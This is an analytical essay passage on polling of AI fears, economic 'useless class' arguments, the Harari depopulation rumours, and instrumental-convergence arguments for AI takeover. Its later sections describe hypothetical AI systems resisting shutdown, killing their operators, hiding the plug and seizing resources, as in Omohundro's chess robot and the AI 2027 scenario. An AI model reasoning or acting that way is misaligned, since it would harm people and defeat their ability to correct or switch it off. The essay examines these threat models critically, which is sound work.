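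"Concerned" is also a mild word. When YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 47 per cent chose "concerned" but only 23 per cent chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". Headline writers often ignore this difference. Three articles from September 2026 appear to describe the same poll by the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) refers to a "moderate risk", while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes the response as fear and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes it as terror.

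A question can also remind people of other threats. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, they most often chose nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34 per cent) and a pandemic (26 per cent). Someone who is concerned about AI when asked only about AI may not pick it from a list of threats.

In 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that the poll's wording had affected the answers, because an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a revised version with 1,000 people and got about the same result. This fits Carpenter and Young's finding that reminding people of killer-robot films did not change most people's views.

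### Why the level of fear doesn't reveal its source

The percentage of people who are worried about AI doesn't show where their worry came from. If 73 per cent were worried, a poll would find the same figure whether they got the worry from films, the news or using AI at work. Landymore presents the Politico result as a sign that Americans believe the warnings of AI companies' leaders, but someone else could attribute the same percentage to *The Terminator*.

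Demographic characteristics are also a poor guide to how much people worry about AI. A study of 16 concerns about AI, which Travis M. wrote up for the website Clearer Thinking, found that they explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern in American data from October 2025. Uğur and Dursun got almost the same result, 8.3 per cent, from age, sex, marital status, employment and use of AI. The remaining 92 per cent includes the effects of personality, news, experience and measurement error, so it can't be used as a measure of the influence of films.

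Americans have known *The Terminator* since 1984, so the film can't by itself explain why concern about AI in Pew's surveys jumped by 14 points within a year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups grew up with much the same films, so something else, perhaps politics or the news they follow, must have caused the difference. Films could still have contributed to the rise by making frightening news easier to believe.

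The reporters who covered the Associated Press-NORC poll also spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. He mentioned *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." But his main concern was losing his job, and he could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

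## Could people become economically surplus, and how did that fear turn into rumours of planned depopulation?

If self-driving trucks took over Interstate 35, freight companies would have no use for Ron Theusch, but the country would have as much food to feed him as before. Economists have argued for about two centuries over whether machines could leave most people without work that employers need. Their arguments concern what employers and governments need, and none of them assumes that anyone wants people dead. In 2022, however, writers and social media users cited one version of the argument as evidence of a plot to kill most of humanity.

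### Surplus to employers

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described a "relative surplus population", meaning more workers than employers currently need, regardless of the food supply. He thought employers would keep reinvesting their profits but spend a growing share on machinery and a shrinking share on wages. New investment would then create fewer jobs for its size. When owners replaced old equipment, their capital would also repel "more and more of the labourers formerly employed by it" (English text from Bibliomania).

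Suppose the employers in a town invest £1,000, half of it in wages, and pay each worker £10. They employ 50 people. A few years later they invest £1,600, but only a quarter of it in wages, so at the same pay they employ 40. Ten people have become surplus, even though the town is richer and its population has not grown. If the employers had invested £2,000, they would have kept all 50. Employment holds up only if investment grows fast enough to make up for the falling share spent on wages, and Marx expected that it often would not.

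Marx was arguing against Malthus. In *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, under the heading "Malthusianism Is Irrelevant", William Blake writes that investment makes people surplus to its needs, and others then blame their unemployment on there being too many of them. Marx quotes a fictional manufacturer who tells redundant workers that they must adjust their numbers to the means of subsistence.

Marx's surplus workers are still useful to employers, though. He calls them an "industrial reserve army", which employers hire in a boom and discharge in a slump, and whose presence discourages other workers from asking for higher pay. Employers would therefore lose something if these people disappeared. Later versions of the argument omit this limited reassurance.

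### Are workers like horses?

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought computers would break the pattern in which displaced workers found other jobs. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers, he wrote in 1982, were taking over white-collar work, "performing first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016)). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared people to farm horses, whose role shrank until tractors had replaced them all.

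The history of horses shows the risk of relying on past trends. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age* reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. There was more work for horses than ever, even though the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express and railways had replaced the stagecoach. In 1900, someone could have cited sixty years of evidence that new technology always creates work for horses, but the internal combustion engine then reversed the trend.

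The change also looked harmless for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that assured farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farmers reported having horses or mules but no tractor. Early tractors could do only part of a horse's work, but manufacturers kept improving them.

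Ordinary productivity figures would not have given much warning either. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that dividing a constant harvest by a falling number of horses makes each horse seem more productive. A farm that harvests 1,000 tonnes with 100 horses gets 10 tonnes per horse. If tractors replace 80 of the horses, the figure rises to 50, even though the remaining horses have not improved. Rising output per worker could mislead people about their own prospects in the same way.

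The usual reply is that there is no fixed amount of work. Machines make goods cheaper, customers buy more of them, and producers need more workers. But this only helps workers if the extra production needs people, and by 1950 a farmer who wanted to plough another field bought more tractor fuel rather than another horse. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that people would lose all their work to a cheaper machine that was a perfect substitute for them. He objects that the comparison with horses depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution. Machines might remain worse than people at some jobs, or customers might prefer a human nurse or priest even when a machine is as good.

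A more basic weakness of the comparison is that horses were property. Their owners decided whether they worked, whether they bred and when they died. People own houses, shares and pensions, and they vote on taxes. They are also the customers. Farmers replaced horses to grow food for people more cheaply, and people would still want that food if machines did all the work.

This protects some people much more than others. Someone with a large portfolio of shares in AI companies could do well without ever working again. The horse comparison is less far-fetched for someone whose only asset is the ability to work, and who would have to depend on other people's votes and taxes.

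### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Another reply doesn't depend on property or votes. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine. Suppose each can do either of two jobs, and an hour's work produces the following.

| | Reports | Garden designs |
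|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for every garden it designs, while the person gives up only two. The machine's owner therefore gains by having it write reports and paying the person anything less than the value of five reports for a garden. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in designing gardens. As long as machine time is scarce, owners will have more valuable uses for it than some of the jobs people can do, so some work will be left for people.

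Even if the argument is right, the work may not pay enough to live on. If an hour of machine time costs $10 and a machine can design a garden for 50 cents, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents to design one. The person still earns more by designing gardens than by writing reports, which would bring in only 20 cents an hour. But if food and rent come to $3 for every hour worked, neither job pays enough to survive. If machine time becomes cheaper, the most a person can earn falls too.

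Horses had a comparative advantage in something too. A farmer in 1950 could surely have found work for one, but keeping it made sense only if the work was worth more than its feed and stabling.

Cheap machines would also lower the price of what people buy. In a comment, the LessWrong post's author asks why the value of human labour would then fall faster than the subsistence wage, which is the least a person can live on. If the cost of living dropped to 10 cents for each hour worked, the garden designer would be comfortable. It might not drop that far, partly because some necessities are hard to make more of. Machines can farm land more efficiently but can't produce much more of it, and people would have to bid against the owners of data centres for land and electricity.

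### Feeding people who aren't needed

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, gave the fear its best-known name. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from his book *Homo Deus*, predicts people who are not only unemployed but unemployable. His argument begins with biology:

1. Every animal, humans included, is a collection of algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, that natural selection has shaped.
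2. A calculation gives the same result whatever the calculator is made of.
3. So there is no reason to think machines will never match or surpass what people do.

Many philosophers would dispute the first step. Even if all three steps are right, they show only that a machine could do any human job, not that it will do so soon or cheaply. For example, a robot that can cut hair would not threaten barbers' jobs if it cost a million dollars.

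Harari's second, more practical argument is that people have made themselves easier to replace by specialising. A robot hunter-gatherer would be very hard to build because it would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds. A taxi driver's job uses only a few of the driver's abilities, so a machine has to be better only at those.

Harari doesn't expect the useless class to starve. He writes that technology will probably make it feasible to support people who do nothing, and worries instead about what would keep them "occupied and content". He suggests drugs and computer games as one possible answer. This is close to the situation in *Player Piano*. Harari treats the extermination of humanity as a different scenario, in which an AI system kills people to stop them switching it off or to pursue some goal of its own, not because they are useless. *How humans might divide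 into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) reports that, at a talk in 2016, he described the division of humanity into these two groups "as a distant possibility".

A society may let people starve even when it can afford to feed them, as happens to the workers in Lem's story. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which companies widely adopt capable AI and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper classes this as an unintentional risk because it requires no single decision or villain. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the sequence, by meeting people's needs after they have lost their jobs.

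### Why governments might neglect people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines whether anyone would provide that protection. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs staff and customers. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the police, those reasons would weaken, even if nobody abolished elections or decided to harm anyone.

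Losses in one part of society could then spread to others. People with less money have less influence over politics, and a government that listens to them less may pass laws that leave them poorer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe through ordinary competition, without a sudden leap in technology and without hostile machines. A company that kept its human staff out of kindness would risk losing business to one that did not, as Domin's rivals would have done in *R.U.R.*

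Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to remain badly governed. A ruler who can pay for an army with oil revenue has little need to tax people and therefore little reason to build schools or listen to complaints. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any government or company that can get its income from machines instead of people.

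Norway has a great deal of oil and a generous welfare state. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that the resource curse depends on a country's institutions at the time. Rich countries also spend large sums on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. Defenders of the disempowerment argument could answer that pensions survive because today's workers expect to need them and the state still depends on those workers. No democracy has yet stopped depending on human work, so there is no direct evidence of how one would then treat its voters.

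*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is doubtful because people who were losing their livelihoods might strike, riot or elect a government that taxed AI heavily. They would also stop buying things, which would hurt the companies that had replaced them. Any of these could slow or stop the process. But a gradual loss gives people no obvious moment to resist, and by the time most of them noticed, a strike might no longer disrupt anything.

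### What has happened to jobs so far

Employers in general still need people. In November 2026 the American unemployment rate was 4 per cent, and new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000 in Thanksgiving week, the lowest number since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The holiday probably lowered the count a little. But employers announced 71 per cent more job cuts in November than in October, and Procter & Gamble and Allstate at least hinted that AI was behind theirs. Until then, most companies that blamed AI for layoffs were technology companies.

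The strongest sign of trouble concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In less exposed occupations, it had grown by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, a gap of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

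Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose in those where AI mainly assists workers. The researchers suggest that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

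*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) doesn't claim to prove that AI is responsible for the employment gap among young workers. It reports that the gap remains after leaving out technology firms or allowing for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is bigger in the payroll data studied than in national surveys.

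In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau study, Tucker also finds that greater exposure to AI is associated with less hiring of early-career workers across most sectors, though some of the shifts seem to have begun at the start of the pandemic. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find a new job, not because they lose their jobs faster.

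*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the "missing" jobs never existed. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

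In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for signs that AI was making it harder for new graduates to find work in the summer of 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 with the rate for the same group in earlier summers. It did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Official figures generally count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the previous four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't searching. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

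Both sets of results can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation, yet is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's survey also includes relatively few recent graduates in any one month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

Remote work may account for some of the effects people attribute to AI, because many desk jobs are exposed to both. A company may hesitate to hire beginners if nobody will be in the office to train them. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was linked to how easily people in an occupation could work from home. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the apparent effect of AI is much weaker in some settings once researchers adjust for remote work. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after that adjustment,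 so the disagreement is unresolved.

*Class of 2026*, from EPI, a think tank that studies workers' interests, notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to have jobs that AI can do, which suggests that something other than AI is weakening the job market for both groups.

Companies that use AI heavily don't seem to be cutting entry-level staff either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the biggest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a growing company can afford both AI and new staff, and it might have hired even more people without the AI.

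Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are small. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the bank's judgement of which cuts AI caused, and it can't include people who were never hired.

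On this evidence, some young people are waiting longer for a first job in their field, probably partly because of AI. They resemble Marx's reserve army more than Harari's useless class, because employers still want workers and may want to hire them later.

### How a forecast became a plot

In an interview that TED posted online on 9 August 2022, Harari said that in the mid-twentieth century Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers for whatever future they had in mind. But in the early twenty-first century, he said, "we just don't need the vast majority of the population", because the future lies in technologies such as AI and bioengineering, to which most people contribute nothing except perhaps their data. The Journal, an Irish news site, reproduces the passage in a fact-check.

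A few minutes later he warned that displaced workers might find it hard to retrain. He also said that if societies treated raising children and building communities as important jobs, and paid people to do them, "maybe these dystopian scenarios will not come true at all."

Leo Hohmann, an American writer, published an article about the interview on 15 August. In the article, reposted in Finnish as *Yuval Noah Harari paljastaa* (Hohmann, 2022), he claims that Harari confirmed in a single sentence what "conspiracy theorists" have said for years: that a globalist elite wants to rid the world of people it considers useless. Facebook users shared a picture of Harari with the article's headline, which claimed that he had spilled the beans. One post said he was devoted to "slaying future generations".

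Several changes turned the forecast into a confession:

- **The comparison disappeared.** Without Roosevelt and Stalin, readers could not tell that Harari was describing how economies had changed. The picture also left out his proposal and the word "dystopian".
- **The speaker acquired an office.** The caption called him a top adviser to the World Economic Forum, which hosts an annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos. Harari has spoken there but is not a Forum official, as Kulkarni (2023), in *Yuval Noah Harari's video on AI falsely linked to a conspiracy theory*, established.
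- **"We" changed its meaning.** In the interview it referred loosely to modern economies. Coming from a supposed adviser to the powerful, it sounded like a small group discussing everyone else.
- **"Not needed" became "not wanted".** No editing was necessary for this, because readers could supply the step themselves, as the robots in *R.U.R.* did when they went from calling people parasites to killing them.

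In October the website NewsPunch, which has published several hoaxes, added a complaint about overpopulation to Harari's remark. Its article, headlined "Evil WEF Leader Caught Planning 'Mass Extinction Event' to Inner Circle", advertised a leaked video. Malashenko (2022), in *'Evil WEF Leader' Was NOT Caught Planning 'Mass Extinction Event'*, found that the video joined two clips that were already public, Harari's remark and a 2019 clip of the Indian guru Sadhguru. Sadhguru said that religious groups wanted more souls and that he wanted "less on the planet". He was talking about the strain on water and forests, and never mentioned killing anyone. Neither man was on the Forum's board. The headline accused the Forum's leader, Klaus Schwab, but he did not speak in either clip.

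The NewsPunch video combined Sadhguru's claim that there are too many people with Harari's claim that people are no longer needed, two ideas that also come together in stories about murderous machines. The headline added a decision to kill them. Like *Soylent Green*, the video gave the threat a human villain. The economic argument is less satisfying because people could end up neglected without anyone having planned it.

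Users also turned Harari's prediction about drugs and video games into a rumour, presenting a clip as a plan, revealed in 2023, to get "useless people" hooked on both. *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'* (Malashenko, 2023) traces the clip to a discussion before the pandemic about the dangers of rapid technological change.

These fact-checks show what Harari meant, but not that he was right. He made the remark in the present tense, and an economy with 4 per cent unemployment plainly still needs most of its workers. His habit of writing about "superfluous people" and "useless bums" also makes him unusually easy to misquote, even when he is describing an attitude he fears.

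Rumours of planned depopulation can start from remarks that have nothing to do with technology. In May 2022 someone cut words from a video of Albert Bourla, the head of the drug company Pfizer, so that he seemed to hope that the world's population would halve by 2023. *Video of Pfizer CEO was deceptively edited to make false claim* (Cercone, 2022) reports that Bourla wanted to halve the number of people who could not afford Pfizer's medicines. Later that year, posts misquoted the primatologist Jane Goodall as recommending a smaller population in a speech to the Forum, according to *Depopulation conspiracy fuelled by misquoted speech* (Atkinson, 2022).

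By 2024 the rumour was spreading without being tied to a real speaker. In *No evidence of a World Economic Forum document*, Czopek (2024) examined a claim that the Forum had confirmed in writing that six billion people would die in 2025. Czopek traced the claim to a website known for misinformation and found no sign that the document existed. The world's population went on to grow in 2025.

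## Would a real AI system have reason to get rid of people?

The best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity is about a machine with an ordinary task and what else would help it succeed. Unlike the depopulation rumours, the argument doesn't depend on any person or machine wanting billions of people dead.

### From chess to murder

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that he said any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only objective is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

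1. The robot does whatever it expects to produce the most wins.
2. It can't win any games after somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that.
3. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.
4. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tuition, so it has a reason to acquire both.
5. Nothing in its objective counts against murder or theft, so it will commit either one if that leads to more wins.

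Suppose the robot expects to win another 1,000 games, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a technician will unplug it for good today. That risk lowers its expected total by 10 wins. If locking the door takes as long as winning one game, the robot gains nine wins on average by locking it, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the technician.

Bostrom (2012) based the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably adopt them. The aims Bostrom lists are staying in operation,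 keeping the same final goals, reasoning better, improving technology and gaining resources.

He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything they want to do.

Bostrom mentions people only near the end of the argument, in a footnote: they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." They could switch the machine off, change its goal or build a rival, which would give it a reason to act against them deliberately. They also occupy land and use energy that the machine could put towards calculating more digits of pi, and they could die as a side effect of its taking those resources.

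### Hawking's anthill

The physicist Stephen Hawking argued in 2015 that the real risk from AI is competence rather than malice. He was answering a teacher of AI who had asked about "The Terminator Conversation", a recurring classroom argument over whether the dangers of AI are overblown (the exchange is reprinted in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, 2015). Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, Hawking said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." He credited Omohundro with the idea that an extremely intelligent AI would seek survival and resources whatever its goal. He used the anthill again in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

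The ants in Hawking's example are in the way, like villagers whose valley a government wants to flood for a dam. But the government would normally have to rehouse the villagers, because they have rights, votes and neighbours who would object. The example assumes that people would have as little standing with a powerful AI system as ants have with an engineer.

A dam floods only one valley, though, so ants survive elsewhere. The example supports a fear of human extinction only if the machine would keep flooding valleys. Bostrom argues that a machine with advanced enough technology might do that, since it could always use extra matter and energy for faster computers, spare copies or stronger defences. He also says that this might not be worthwhile for an agent without easy ways to gather resources, and that equally powerful rivals would complicate the calculation.

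### Comparison with the machines in fiction

| | A.L.I.E. | Agent Smith | Skynet | Omohundro's chess robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it judge people's worth? | Only in part: it leaves the dead out of its result | Yes, it calls them a plague | No | No |
| Does it need hostility? | No | Yes, he is disgusted by people | No, only a belief that they threaten it | No |
| Does it aim at a smaller population? | Yes | Yes, he wants a cure | No, it wants nobody able to switch it off | No |

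Skynet is the closest match, although it has a reputation as the silliest version of the fear. It launches the missiles for the same reason the chess robot attacks the roboticist, which is to avoid being switched off. Smith is the furthest away because his argument depends on contempt for people, which a machine calculating digits of pi would not feel.

A.L.I.E. resembles the chess robot in treating killing as a means to an end. But A.L.I.E.'s objective is about people, so the number of people affects how well it does. In the calculation with 1,000 units, the machine added or removed people because their number, *N*, was part of its formula. The chess robot's objective doesn't include *N*. It might kill only one person who stood near the plug, or it might kill everybody, but the size of the population wouldn't be its reason in either case.

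### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest current statement of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that people who build a superhuman AI system will, by default, lose control of it.

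*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that the issue "is not malice, but indifference." Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* quotes Yudkowsky's older line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else," and adds that living things also contain a lot of energy.

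A machine might not keep people even if it valued something about them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the book's website, gives the example of an AI system that cares about symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the system could make far more symmetrical things out of the same material, as Lem's governing machine did when it turned the Phools into discs.

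The argument therefore depends heavily on how little the machine cares about people. The website's *Resources for Chapter 5* says that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". A small amount might be enough, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a machine able to collect the rest could leave Earth alone while giving up almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine with no concern for people has no reason to give up even that. The machine would also start out on Earth, and people might try to stop it before it could reach the rest of the Sun's energy. Some researchers who take the danger seriously still think that an AI system trained on human writing could easily end up caring a little about people. This disagreement explains much of the difference between predicting that "AI might take control" and predicting that "everyone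 dies".

People also dispute whether a machine that could want something terrible probably would. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The problem* (2025), says that most of the goals a superhuman AI could have would be very bad for people. This may be true and still tell us little about which goals an AI would probably have. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because nobody writes a book by choosing letters at random.

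Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers don't write an AI system's goals directly, but train the system and hope that the goals come out right. Their book compares this with human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Rewarding helpful answers could likewise produce a system that pursues something else that accompanied those answers during training. Unlike natural selection, though, developers have intentions to check the results against, so they can test a system, notice some of its faults and train it again.

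MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively soon. The estimate is based on their confidence in a chain of disputed steps, and there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate it from.

### When the argument becomes a story

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the middle part of the book "tells a specific sci-fi story about how disaster might happen", with caveats that it is only an example. The story is about an invented AI system named Sable. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the book's website, explains the arguments behind particular sentences in the story. For instance, training leaves Sable with a tendency never to waste a scarce resource, which illustrates the claim that training a system to be effective also gives it something like wants.

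*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, mixes the two more thoroughly. It narrates the near future in dated episodes about a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, and separate papers forecast computing power, research speed and the systems' likely goals. The story has two endings. In one, the American company slows down and ends up with AI systems it can control, while its Chinese rival keeps racing and ends up with a misaligned one. In the other, both companies keep racing, AI systems come to run the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everybody with biological weapons because people are in their way. This is the same motive that Omohundro gave his chess robot, and nobody in the story says that there are too many people.

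Writing a scenario means saying who does what and when, which makes gaps in the reasoning easier to spot. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even as it makes the story easier to imagine. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. A disaster might also happen in some other way, but the story can't provide an estimate of how likely that is. Someone who finds the forecast of computing power sound has also learned nothing about whether the machines would use biological weapons.

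### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind language models, thinks people who fear this confuse intelligence with ambition. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank. They argued that machines have no such history, so making them more intelligent would not make them want power.

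This is a good reply to the robots in *R.U.R.*, who boast of being stronger and more intelligent than their makers. It doesn't refute Omohundro, whose robot has no interest in rank and takes over only as much as it needs to win at chess. Bostrom also warns against attributing human passions to machines, but he would say that power could be useful even to a machine with no wish for it.

LeCun gave a stronger reply in an online debate the same year. He argued that a designer can add safeguards to an objective, and that a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. In the earlier calculation, the chess robot gained nine wins by locking the door. If its designer subtracts 50 points for locking anyone out, it will leave the door open. Omohundro himself calls for cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

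It is difficult to foresee every case, and the robot with the penalty for locked doors might hide the plug instead. Limited tasks are not automatically safe either. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it might go on checking and gather more resources for further checks. But this happens only if checking uses up nothing that matters to its goal, and only if it is designed to make the probability of success as high as possible. A machine designed to stop once success was 99 per cent likely would count its paperclips and finish.

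Real systems also differ from the chess robot, which compares every action by a single score. Training gives a language model a mixture of tendencies, and the model may have no single objective that it pursues across conversations. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument, which assumes that resources and survival promote almost any goal, needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making success more likely, then whether resources and survival promote a goal depends on the circumstances. For example, robbing a bank might pay for chess lessons, but it would also bring the police, who could stop the robber from taking them.

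MIRI expects real systems to become more like the chess robot because goal-directed behaviour is useful to the companies that sell them. Customers want an assistant that can finish a long job and work around obstacles without asking for help. It is hard to train a system to overcome obstacles in general but make an exception for people.

### Did the fear come from fiction?

Another objection, made by the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), is that claims of existential risk from AI grew out of fiction that scientists read too literally.

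Her history begins with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants spend several years debating whether a mangle, a device for wringing out laundry, is dangerous enough to destroy. Butler later explained that his chapters on machines were an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". But the mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the film's computer, HAL, later inspired AI researchers.

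Heffernan thinks the fear of rogue machines also has a psychological function. In her view, the AI industry can't admit its own responsibility for environmental and social damage, and unconsciously substitutes a threat from machines. She mentions surveillance, biased data, copyright violation, the concentration of wealth and the industry's heavy use of resources. Grba (2025) makes the related criticism in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, partly because its core theoretical assumptions are vague and partly because there is something to gain.

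Heffernan makes a good case that fiction influenced Turing and Good, but an idea can come from a story and still be correct. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and other chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results. Turing referred to Butler, but he also gave reasons that can be judged separately. He thought that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

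If someone believes in the danger mainly because many experts do, the origin of the idea does matter. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence if they all took the idea from the same few books and films than if each reached it independently.

Her claim about unconscious displacement would be hard to test, and someone can be wrong about superintelligence without hiding from guilt about data centres. The charge of distraction is easier to check. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent evidence of it among the public, but they didn't measure what lawmakers spend their time on or where investors put their money. The damage is a reason to regulate the industry in any case, but it doesn't show that the industry's future products will be safe, since a company can harm the environment and also build a dangerous machine.

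Heffernan's most persuasive complaint is that fiction often takes the place of proof, whereas climate scientists have spent decades collecting measurements. The chess robot and Sable are both invented.

### What evidence would help

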